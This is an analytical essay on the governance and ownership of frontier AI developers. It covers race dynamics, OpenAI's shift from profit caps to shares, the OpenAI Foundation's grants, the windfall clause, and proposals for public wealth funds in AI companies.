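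Someone on a fixed salary usually wants their employer to be fairly cautious, because they could lose their job if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Holding shares gives them a reason to want the company to take risks. An engineer or a cloud provider can also cripple an AI developer by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder can't do. The chapter's main example is Altman's reinstatement in 2023, though its account of what happened inside OpenAI is admittedly speculative.

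Anthropic has since gone public, but a hostile bidder couldn't buy control of it, because the founders can outvote all the other shareholders. The argument about superstakeholders still applies to its employees and to Amazon and Google.

If the chapter is right, a nonprofit that paid only salaries would avoid some of the pressure. But it would struggle to hire because rivals could offer shares worth millions. Its staff could also still leave if they disliked a decision. The chapter describes ways to keep shares but change the incentive. A developer could give staff more shares if it met its safety goals, but these awards usually run for three years, and harm might take longer to appear. It could also take out a loan that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, with the new shares diluting everyone else's holdings. Few investors are likely to want such loans on the scale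 AGI needs.

The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements. Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, similarly wrote weeks after Altman's return that clever corporate governance could not be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (Board Agenda (2023)). This reasoning supports regulation at least as much as nonprofit control, since a nonprofit already controlled OpenAI when its staff revolted.

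### How rivalry shortens the time for safety

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that private developers' incentive to beat their competitors to market may lead all of them to spend less time on safety than they would like. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of race mathematically in 2013.

In a simple version of their model, two teams compete to build AGI. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AGI won't cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety work takes time, so a team's speed is its skill minus *s*, and the faster team wins. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the other team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much it minds losing.

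Suppose the better team is ahead by *L* in skill and has safety level *s*. The other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. Winning would then be worth about *s* − *L* to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. Cutting safety is therefore worthwhile whenever *e* × *s* is greater than *L*, so the leader can stay ahead only if *s* is no higher than *L* / *e*.

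With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is four in five. With the same lead and an *e* of 0.4, the chance is one in two. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

A developer with investors probably minds losing more, because the winner may take most of the customers. But *e* can be high for other reasons. A government may think that an enemy with AGI would be almost as bad as a disaster, and a scientist may badly want the credit. OpenAI was purely a nonprofit when it wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the leading edge. In 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project brought its target date forward by two years, a few months after the new company later named Celera announced that it would sequence the genome sooner. In September 2026, President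 Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, Condon reported.

The heads of the leading companies now largely accept that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. On 30 November 2026, within hours of Amodei's essay calling for laws to slow frontier AI, Altman and Brockman wrote that common safety standards were needed so that more careful companies would not fall behind. They also proposed limiting how far AI could exceed human intelligence, with developers raising the limit as they grew more confident in safety. 凤凰网 notes that they did not explain how anyone would enforce this and left out any role for government.

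A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing industry-wide limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture all of what models gain by reasoning step by step.

These statements are useful evidence because they come from people who feel the pressure. But those people also have a stake in the matter, since a leading company may welcome a limit that stops others from catching up. The companies have not slowed much either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some releases or pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping".

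Competition law may make it harder for rival developers to agree to hold back their products, because such an agreement can look like a cartel. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an investigation may deter developers from a joint pause that would be good for everyone, and suggests new legislation or official guidance to protect this kind of cooperation. That would address the race directly without changing ownership.

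### Turning the laboratories into nonprofits

Some economists also want to change who owns the AI laboratories. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth is likely to serve growth even when that harms people. They propose converting the core laboratories into not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and collective ownership. A nonprofit has no owners in the usual sense, so this presumably means something like a cooperative whose members can vote but can't take the profits. O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong case for national or international control, because AGI affects everyone, not only the laboratories' staff.

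A conversion would remove shareholders' claims, as the second premise requires, but it would do less to ease the race. If a government turned five competing companies into charities, they would still compete, each with a reputation to protect and a belief that the others were less careful. O'Neill and colleagues expect the race to ease once nobody is pursuing profit, but the model above supports them only if losing then matters much less to each team. Merging the five into one would end the race within a country whether or not the new body made a profit.

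Converting existing companies would also be very expensive. The American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and at its first-day value Anthropic alone would cost about a quarter of annual federal spending. A cheaper rule could apply only to future laboratories, or only to systems above a capability threshold. Investors would then price in the risk of conversion, and developers might move abroad or claim that their systems fell just short of the threshold.

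Fan and Nguyen's smaller proposal, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, is to amend corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. The OpenAI Foundation already has such a committee, so the requirement would mainly affect developers whose founders did not choose to create one. It would cost almost nothing, though a committee of directors who hold shares might rarely object.

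### Power that the law could not take back

The first three premises could apply to a chemical plant or an airline. The fourth is more specific to AGI, because a system that could do most work might make its owner very hard to govern.

Power over AI has already moved a long way towards companies. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models from 2022 that Stanford University tracks, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025). In 2021, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as the US government gave to all non-defence academic research on AI. Chesterman compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of the world's trade and had its own army.

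Parliament eventually took that power back, over several decades. It ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, stopped it trading altogether in 1833, and transferred its territory to the Crown in 1858 after a huge rebellion, without giving Indians a vote. Parliament succeeded partly because the company depended on it for loans and for the renewal of its charter.

A developer with AGI might need a government much less. Governments can usually discipline companies because officials and police obey the law and are paid from taxes, which fall mostly on people's work. If AGI did most of the work, a government might get much of its revenue from the developer and use the developer's systems to run its offices and armed forces. It could still pass a law against the developer but might be unable to enforce it.

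Chesterman also cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control early on, before anyone knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is obvious, controlling it is slow and expensive. This is a good reason to settle who will own AGI before it exists, but a weaker reason to choose a nonprofit. Two state attorneys general were still able to change OpenAI's plans in 2025, so governments have some time to write rules for companies too.

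A nonprofit board could be just as hard to remove as a private owner. Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to sacrifice for humanity. They are concerned with the conflict between these individuals and investors, but the public didn't choose these individuals either. A charity's directors can't legally leave AGI to their children or spend its profits on themselves. That is a real advantage over private owners, but only if courts can enforce the rule. If AGI made a private owner too powerful for the courts, it would do the same for a charity's board. The same worry applies to a government that owned AGI and no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

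### Which premises depend on profit

If a regulator could measure the risk of every release and charge the developer for it in advance, the charge in the first example would be $50 billion for a release that earns $10 billion. No developer would go ahead, and shareholders would be the first to object if one tried. Developers, rather than outsiders, would pay for the risk, including any they added by cutting corners to win a race. The first premise is therefore a complaint about weak regulation. So is the third, at least within one country, though between countries it is a complaint about the lack of a treaty. The fourth is about any concentration of power that the law can't reach, whether or not it earns a profit.

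Nobody can measure the risk that well, so the second premise becomes an objection to profit itself. The developer knows far more about its models than a regulator does. Its staff decide which dangers to look for and whether a strange result is worth another month of tests. Regulators will never see most of these judgements, and staff whose shares rise in value with each release have a reason to decide that a strange result is probably unimportant.

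The profit motive can also weaken the regulation meant to correct it. In August 2025, investors and executives, including Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, and OpenAI now asks for "government interventions that shift incentives" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A nonprofit with a large business could also lobby against regulation, although its staff would personally gain less from winning.

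The objection is to letting the people who judge AGI's risks profit from judging them to be small, and it doesn't require a ban on selling AGI. A developer could partly address it by paying its safety staff and directors fixed salaries while charging customers as usual. Investors and other employees would still want to release the system, but they would have to persuade people with no financial stake in the decision.

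## Profit caps and shares: what a charity receives from very large profits

Letting people with no financial stake decide when to release AGI doesn't settle who receives the money it earns. OpenAI has tried two ways of giving a charity part of that money: profit caps until October 2025, and shares since then. The charity would receive far more under the caps if AGI earned enormous profits, but more from the shares if profits were only large.

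### How the caps worked

Under the 2019 design, the company would pay profits to investors and employees first, each up to a limit. For the earliest investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $500 million, the investor would keep it all and the nonprofit would get nothing. If it earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

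The cap limited what investors received, not what the company charged or earned. OpenAI had no duty to pay out profits to anyone. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company had warned investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. Only directors without a stake in the company could vote on payouts.

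The nonprofit had a second, smaller claim. In 2019 it gave the company some assets in return for a capped stake of its own, which an independent valuer had priced.

OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower, because later investors took less risk. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round and that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". Microsoft's president later projected a return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, which is about seven times the stake and fits Altman's remark.

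The same post cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of $92 billion would reach roughly $570 billion after ten years. If the company's profits grew more slowly than the caps, they might never reach them. If the reports were right, OpenAI had weakened the nonprofit's claim before abolishing it.

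### The shares and the warrant

The Foundation's 26% stake from the recapitalisation was larger than OpenAI had first proposed. In September 2025 the company planned to give it a stake worth over $100 billion, or roughly 20%, which a person familiar with the plan told the South China Morning Post was a minimum. At a valuation of $500 billion, the extra six percentage points were worth about $30 billion.

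The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire shares later at a set price. OpenAI says the Foundation will get shares under it only if the share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. If the price passed that level in 2035 but fell back below it by 2040, the Foundation would apparently get nothing from the warrant.

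NBC News' *A nonprofit on top, billions below* estimates that OpenAI would have to be worth $5 trillion in 2040 to meet the condition that its share price rise tenfold. That is right only if the number of shares stays the same. If OpenAI sold new shares and increased the total by a fifth, it would have to be worth $6 trillion to meet the condition.

OpenAI told NBC News that it couldn't say how much equity the warrant would provide because the amount would "scale with performance". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, cites a report by The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. The report's source was one unnamed person involved in the talks.

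The Foundation's first tax filing since the change gives a value for both holdings. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant, which has a value even though no one yet knows whether it will pay out.

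Most of this wealth exists only on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. To spend it, the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or wait for dividends. Selling shares reduces its part of any later profits, but not its right to appoint the company's directors. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported in November 2026, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. The Foundation's stake is probably below 26% now, because OpenAI has sold new shares to other investors.

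### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the capped claims of all investors and employees add up to $1 trillion, and ignore the warrant and the nonprofit's own capped stake. Let *V* be the total value the company eventually has to divide, in trillions of dollars. Under the caps, the charity gets *V* − 1, or nothing if *V* is less than 1. With 26% of the shares, it gets 0.26 × *V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* − 1 = 0.26 × *V*, which makes *V* about 1.35.

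| Value to divide | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

OpenAI's latest valuation is just below the point where the charity would receive the same amount from profit caps as from a share. That doesn't make the two equally good, because a valuation is roughly an average over many possible futures, and what the charity would receive under the caps varies greatly between them.

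Suppose the company will turn out to be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. At $1 trillion, the caps would give the charity nothing. If the chance of $10 trillion is 2%, the caps give the charity $180 billion on average and the shares about $307 billion. If the chance is 10%, the caps give $900 billion and the shares $494 billion. The caps give more on average whenever the chance is above about 4%.

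The warrant makes up for some of this, but probably not much. At $5 trillion, the charity would receive $4 trillion under the caps and $1.3 trillion from its shares. Even if the warrant added $900 billion, it would close only a third of the gap.

A charity could still reasonably prefer the shares. The first $260 billion would probably do more good than the same amount added to $8 trillion, so the average payout is not the only consideration. The shares may also provide money sooner. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stresses that the nonprofit now has a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", whereas under the caps it might have waited decades for investors to reach their limits.

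But a company is most likely to earn $10 trillion in a future where its systems have replaced a lot of paid work, which is also when people without wages would most need the charity's money. The old claim was a kind of insurance against that future, and a fixed percentage of the shares provides less of it.

The caps also had the drawback that they could give the charity and investors opposite preferences about risk. Suppose the company can choose between a safe plan that is certain to make it worth $1 trillion and a gamble with an even chance of $2 trillion or nothing. With 26% of the shares, the charity expects $260 billion either way. Under the caps, it expects nothing from the safe plan and $500 billion from the gamble. Investors prefer the safe plan, because it gives them the full $1 trillion and the gamble gives them only half of that on average.

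The profit caps made investors more cautious, but they gave the nonprofit, which controlled the company, a financial incentive to take risks. Its directors were supposed to put humanity's safety ahead of the nonprofit's income, and perhaps they would have. Somebody who cares mainly about safety might still prefer a charity that gains nothing on average from such risks. The new warrant restores some of that incentive, since it pays only after a huge success.

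### Whether the charity got a fair price

Critics say the nonprofit gave up its most valuable asset, its claim on extremely large profits. In an April 2025 petition, published by the San Francisco Foundation, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the "full value" of the charity's assets and move them to an independent nonprofit. In its reply to Bonta, OpenAI described the nonprofit's "capped and residual equity stakes" as its main charitable assets. The residual stake was the claim on everything above the caps.

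Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the loss at more than $250 billion and considers more than $500 billion plausible. He also quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, as saying that from the public's point of view, OpenAI might be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history".

Investors and employees could never receive more than the sum of their caps, so the nonprofit's claims were worth at least the company's value minus that sum. The columnist Matt Levine had estimated the sum at about $272 billion. If he was right, the nonprofit's claims on a $500 billion company were worth at least $228 billion, almost $100 billion more than the shares it got. If the company was worth $1 trillion, the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly looking to go public, the claims were worth at least $728 billion and the new shares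 were worth $260 billion. Mowshowitz's figures fit the higher valuation better.

Levine's estimate is the weak point in this calculation. He made it before OpenAI raised a lot more money, and rising caps would have increased the sum further. Mowshowitz thinks the estimate was too low even at the time. For a 26% stake to be a fair exchange at a $500 billion valuation, the capped claims had to be worth about $370 billion, or a little over $340 billion if the warrant was worth what the tax filing later reported. The claims may have been worth that much, but OpenAI does not seem to have published the caps needed to check.

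OpenAI responds that the caps deterred the investment needed to create any of this value. A claim on all profits above the caps is worth nothing if the company falls behind and never reaches them. OpenAI wrote in its letter to Bonta that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined to invest because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares.

This could justify the exchange, but only if removing the caps makes the company much more valuable. In the invented example, the Foundation gets $780 billion from an uncapped company worth $3 trillion, the same as it would get from a capped company worth $1.78 trillion. Removing the caps would therefore have to increase the company's value by about 70% for the Foundation to break even. If the uncapped company were worth $10 trillion, removing the caps would need to have nearly tripled its value.

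Luigi Zingales, the University of Chicago economist who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, argues in a passage Lovely quotes that a cap of 100 times the capital invested hardly constrains fundraising. That is convincing, but later investors seem to have had much lower caps. Somebody who invested at a valuation of $300 billion with a cap of seven times their investment would reach it when the company was worth about $2.1 trillion, which an optimistic investor might well expect. OpenAI could have raised such a cap to 50 times the investment instead of abolishing it, and the charity would have kept its claim on the very largest profits.

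Mowshowitz objects that even if new investors insisted on uncapped shares, OpenAI had no need to lift the caps on money it had already received. But the existing investors had some power to insist. Microsoft could block the restructuring. Some investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI kept its old structure, though Mowshowitz is probably right that nobody who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for a refund when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could more credibly threaten to withhold the $22.5 billion of its investment that it had not yet approved. It approved the money as the deal went through.

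Altman gave another reason in May 2025, writing that caps made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But strong competition would hold down OpenAI's profits, so investors would be less likely to reach their caps and would lose less by keeping them. Lovely therefore takes the effort to remove the caps as a sign that investors saw a real chance of reaching them. Investors may also have disliked the caps because they were complicated and hard to compare with a rival's ordinary shares. This explanation is closer to what OpenAI told Bonta.

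Lovely uses the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's potential global value to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, the largest figure in the dispute. Under the caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit and less than 1% to Microsoft. Mowshowitz calls this way of valuing the company "deeply silly". He still thinks that most of the money OpenAI might make is in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, which is where the nonprofit's claim under the caps was worth the most.

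Neither attorney general published a finding that the price was fair. California Attorney General Bonta agreed in a memorandum not to object to the deal, which OpenAI had stated was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He wrote that he knew of no facts to the contrary and was relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told him.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, examined the price more directly and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice lists fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three main concerns. Her announcement does not include Moelis's conclusions or an estimate of what the old claim was worth. She would presumably have objected if the bank had called the price indefensible. But a bank can consider a wide range of prices fair, and Jennings may have accepted a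 lower one in return for the concessions on safety and control. Mowshowitz, who is scathing about the financial terms, thinks those concessions matter more than the money if they last.

OpenAI's directors approved the terms unanimously, with independent financial advice. Outsiders could check the price much better if OpenAI published the old caps and the warrant's formula, and Jennings released the Moelis analysis.

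## Ways to distribute the gains

The OpenAI Foundation's shares help people only when the Foundation spends the money, and its directors choose when and on whom. Other proposals would remove that choice, either by binding a company to share its gains before it gets rich or by having a government collect the money. But governments usually pay their own citizens, while OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity.

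### What the OpenAI Foundation gives away

In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with the problems AI creates. It gave no time frame, as Newsday noted. The following March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it towards the $25 billion.

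The health programme started with Alzheimer's disease. The Foundation wants researchers to use AI to work out how the disease develops, find measurable signs of it, and look for existing drugs that might help. It also plans to fund open health data and work on underfunded deadly diseases. The resilience programme covers children's safety, protection against natural and engineered outbreaks, and independent tests of AI models. The testing is a little awkward for the Foundation, because a bad result for OpenAI's models could lower the value of the Foundation's shares.

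Taylor also promised "substantial resources" for dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Of everything Taylor announced, this commitment came closest to helping people who lose their wages to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's website now lists three priority programmes (life sciences, resilience, and civil society and philanthropy), and jobs is not one of them, though the foundation may be paying for this work under another heading.

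The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to the tax filing quoted by Slashdot. Nearly all of it went to 208 American nonprofits for work such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025)). By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to Eastmoney's Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026).

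A billion dollars is a lot for a new charity, but it is only about 0.6% of the $167 billion the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the rule doesn't apply because the Foundation is not legally a private foundation. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to fulfil its pledge.

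The OpenAI Foundation has decent reasons to start spending slowly. In August it described its team as "still small" and was hiring for more than 20 jobs. A charity that spends billions before it has the staff to choose projects will probably waste a lot. The Foundation may also expect its shares to keep rising, so that a dollar kept today pays for more research later. But if OpenAI's shares halved, the Foundation would lose more than three times its pledge. At the November valuation, it could cover the pledge by selling about one share in thirteen.

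The OpenAI Foundation's community grants have so far gone only to groups in the United States. In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., including a legal aid office in California and a jazz workshop in Nashville (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). Recipients may use any company's AI, or none. The Foundation's medical research could help people far beyond the United States, for example through a treatment for Alzheimer's, if they could afford it.

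### The windfall clause

With a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed rates that work like income tax brackets, with the brackets based on the company's profits as a share of the world's annual output.

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Portion it gives away |
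|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The first $268 billion of profit is exempt. The company gives away 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

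Almost no company would owe anything today. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the first $120 billion of profit would be exempt. Only a handful of companies have ever earned more than that in a year. A company with $200 billion of profit would owe $800 million. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, would owe nothing.

The long wait was part of the appeal, because a promise that will probably never fall due costs very little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, compared with the $414 million (also in 2010 dollars) that the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (A discount rate of exactly 10% gives nearly $1 billion, but even that is small for a large technology company.)

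Signing would cost far more now. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same amount starting in about ten years, the promise would cost it around $190 billion at the same discount rate. That is more than a tenth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. The legal case for signing may also have weakened. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors could lawfully sign because American courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the directors agree to it. Directors would find $650 million much easier to defend to shareholders than $190 billion, though those of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to accept the larger cost.

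The clause would also be difficult to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes, clever accounting and companies that simply refuse to pay. Under their brackets, a company could save a lot by moving profits around. If the company in their example split into two, each earning $2.5 trillion, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would pay about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. A well-written clause would count related companies as one. It would be harder to catch a developer that charged low prices to a business partner that hadn't signed the clause and let the partner make the profit.

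Signing a pledge to share future profits puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage before it has any profits. The developer still has a reason to earn more, because it always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, but an investor choosing between two similar developers would rather own the one that hasn't signed. If all the leading developers signed together, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, though a newcomer could still refuse.

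Some people object that governments should tax windfall profits instead, so that elected politicians decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they argue that a windfall clause needs a few companies to agree, while a large tax reform needs a political majority. A clause can also pay people in any country. *Democratising AI* (2023), which discusses the clause as a middle way, also raises the concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits.

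No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's old profit cap came closest, though its terms were much more generous to the charity.

### Public shares in AI companies

Shares in AI companies are worth something as soon as investors expect a windfall, so a government that owns them doesn't have to wait for one. OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump all supported some version of this idea in 2026, but they disagree about how the public should get the shares and whether the public should vote them.

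#### OpenAI's public wealth fund

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026)). The fund would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. It could buy shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. According to the passages quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI left it to politicians and AI companies to work out where the fund's money would come from.

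That leaves out who pays, which is the hardest part. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would hand over about $31 billion of shares a year. It could do this even in years when it lost money, because issuing new shares doesn't require cash. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years and half after 28.

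In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) questioned OpenAI's motives, pointing out that it released the document while facing tougher competition and preparing to go public. Gardels was also wary but thought the ideas were more ambitious than anything politicians had offered. OpenAI calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". In a June update, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI said it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund. It has not committed any of its own shares to the proposed fund.

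#### Sanders's bill

On 18 June Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, published a bill under which companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their shares. The tax would cover data centres, computing equipment and advanced robotics as well as AI models, and each company would have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days. A company that reached $200 million later would owe the tax then.

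The companies would pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, by the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury, so the existing owners would own half of the company instead of all of it.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Seats would be reserved for people with particular backgrounds, including labour, AI safety and privacy, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose people to sit on each company's board. With half the votes, it could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need other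 shareholders' support to pass anything. The tax applies to every class of share, so the commission would presumably also get half of the special shares that let the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust appoint directors.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, which his office said could provide "more than $1,000 to everyone in America" in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill also allows the money to go to health care, education and housing. But 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million Americans, so payments of that size would use up the annual payout.

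The fund also probably could not raise $350 billion a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. A company pays the same dividend on every ordinary share, so the companies would have to pay the other shareholders $350 billion too. The total of $700 billion would be more than all the companies in the S&P 500 index paid in dividends in 2024. A 5% dividend at Anthropic's first-day value would be about $87 billion, over twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable yet. The payments would therefore probably be far below $1,000 for some years, unless Congress added money from elsewhere.

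Sanders's office says that the companies, rather than the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. But taxpayers would own half the companies, so their stake would lose value too, even though they would not have paid for it. If the companies' value halved, the fund would fall to $3.5 trillion, and a 5% payout would fall to about $510 a person.

When Sanders published the bill, Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

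#### Trump's voluntary stakes

President Trump has discussed public stakes in AI companies that the companies would agree to. In June 2026 he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies about giving "pieces" to the public, so that it "essentially becomes a partner". In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, without mentioning AI. American Action Forum reports that his administration has since taken shares in more than a dozen companies. One was the chipmaker Intel, which gave the government about 10% of its shares in August 2025 in return for grants, most of which the government had already promised it.

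Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that there is still no formal fund and that a president can't create one by executive order. The talks with AI companies don't seem to have produced a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's October registration statement lists five classes of shares, none of them for the government. Nobody has settled who would receive the returns from a voluntary stake, and without a law, a later president could spend them on something else.

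### Objections to public shares

The most obvious objection to Sanders's bill is that it takes half of people's property without paying them. The constitutional right to compensation doesn't cover taxes, but the Constitution makes a national tax on owning property very difficult, because Congress has to divide such a tax among the states by population. The bill describes its tax as an excise on "systemically important AI activity", probably to avoid both problems. A court might still treat it as a taking, since the government would receive ownership and votes instead of cash.

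Sanders replies that the public has already contributed, because developers trained their models on books, songs and conversations by millions of people. *Democratising AI* similarly argues for sharing profits to compensate people for the work behind the training data. DeHaven answers that the funds in Norway and Alaska differ because they came from oil and other resources that the government already owned or controlled. The American government never owned the books, and even if the writers deserve something, it's hard to see why the right amount is half, or why a company that builds robots should pay the same share as one that trains models.

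The tax would also hit owners few people would call oligarchs. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13%. At the November valuation, about $162 billion that the charity holds for the benefit of humanity would go to a fund for Americans. A foreign pension fund with shares in Anthropic would lose half of them. Later investors in AI start-ups would know that the government would take half of any company whose sales reached $200 million, so they would pay less for the shares or invest in something else.

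A second worry is that the government would start to want what shareholders want. It already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and DeHaven argues that it can't stay neutral if it also owns part of them. If a safety law lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and a 5% payout would shrink by about $100 a person. Voters notice smaller payouts. Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the state's oil dividend in 2016, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising larger payments.

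Supporters can reply that governments already profit from growth through taxes and still pass laws that cost companies money. Sanders's bill also requires the fund's directors to pursue worker welfare and public safety "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". This would protect directors who voted for caution from other shareholders. It would protect them less from citizens who wanted bigger payments, and they must also pursue financial solvency.

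American Action Forum's main concern is that companies might compete for the White House's favour rather than for customers, and use the government's seat on their boards to keep out new rivals. Sanders's limit of four commissioners from one party is meant to prevent this. But Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions in 2025, so the limit might not stop a determined president from pressuring this one. Voluntary stakes have no commission, and a company that needs government contracts may not feel free to refuse to give one.

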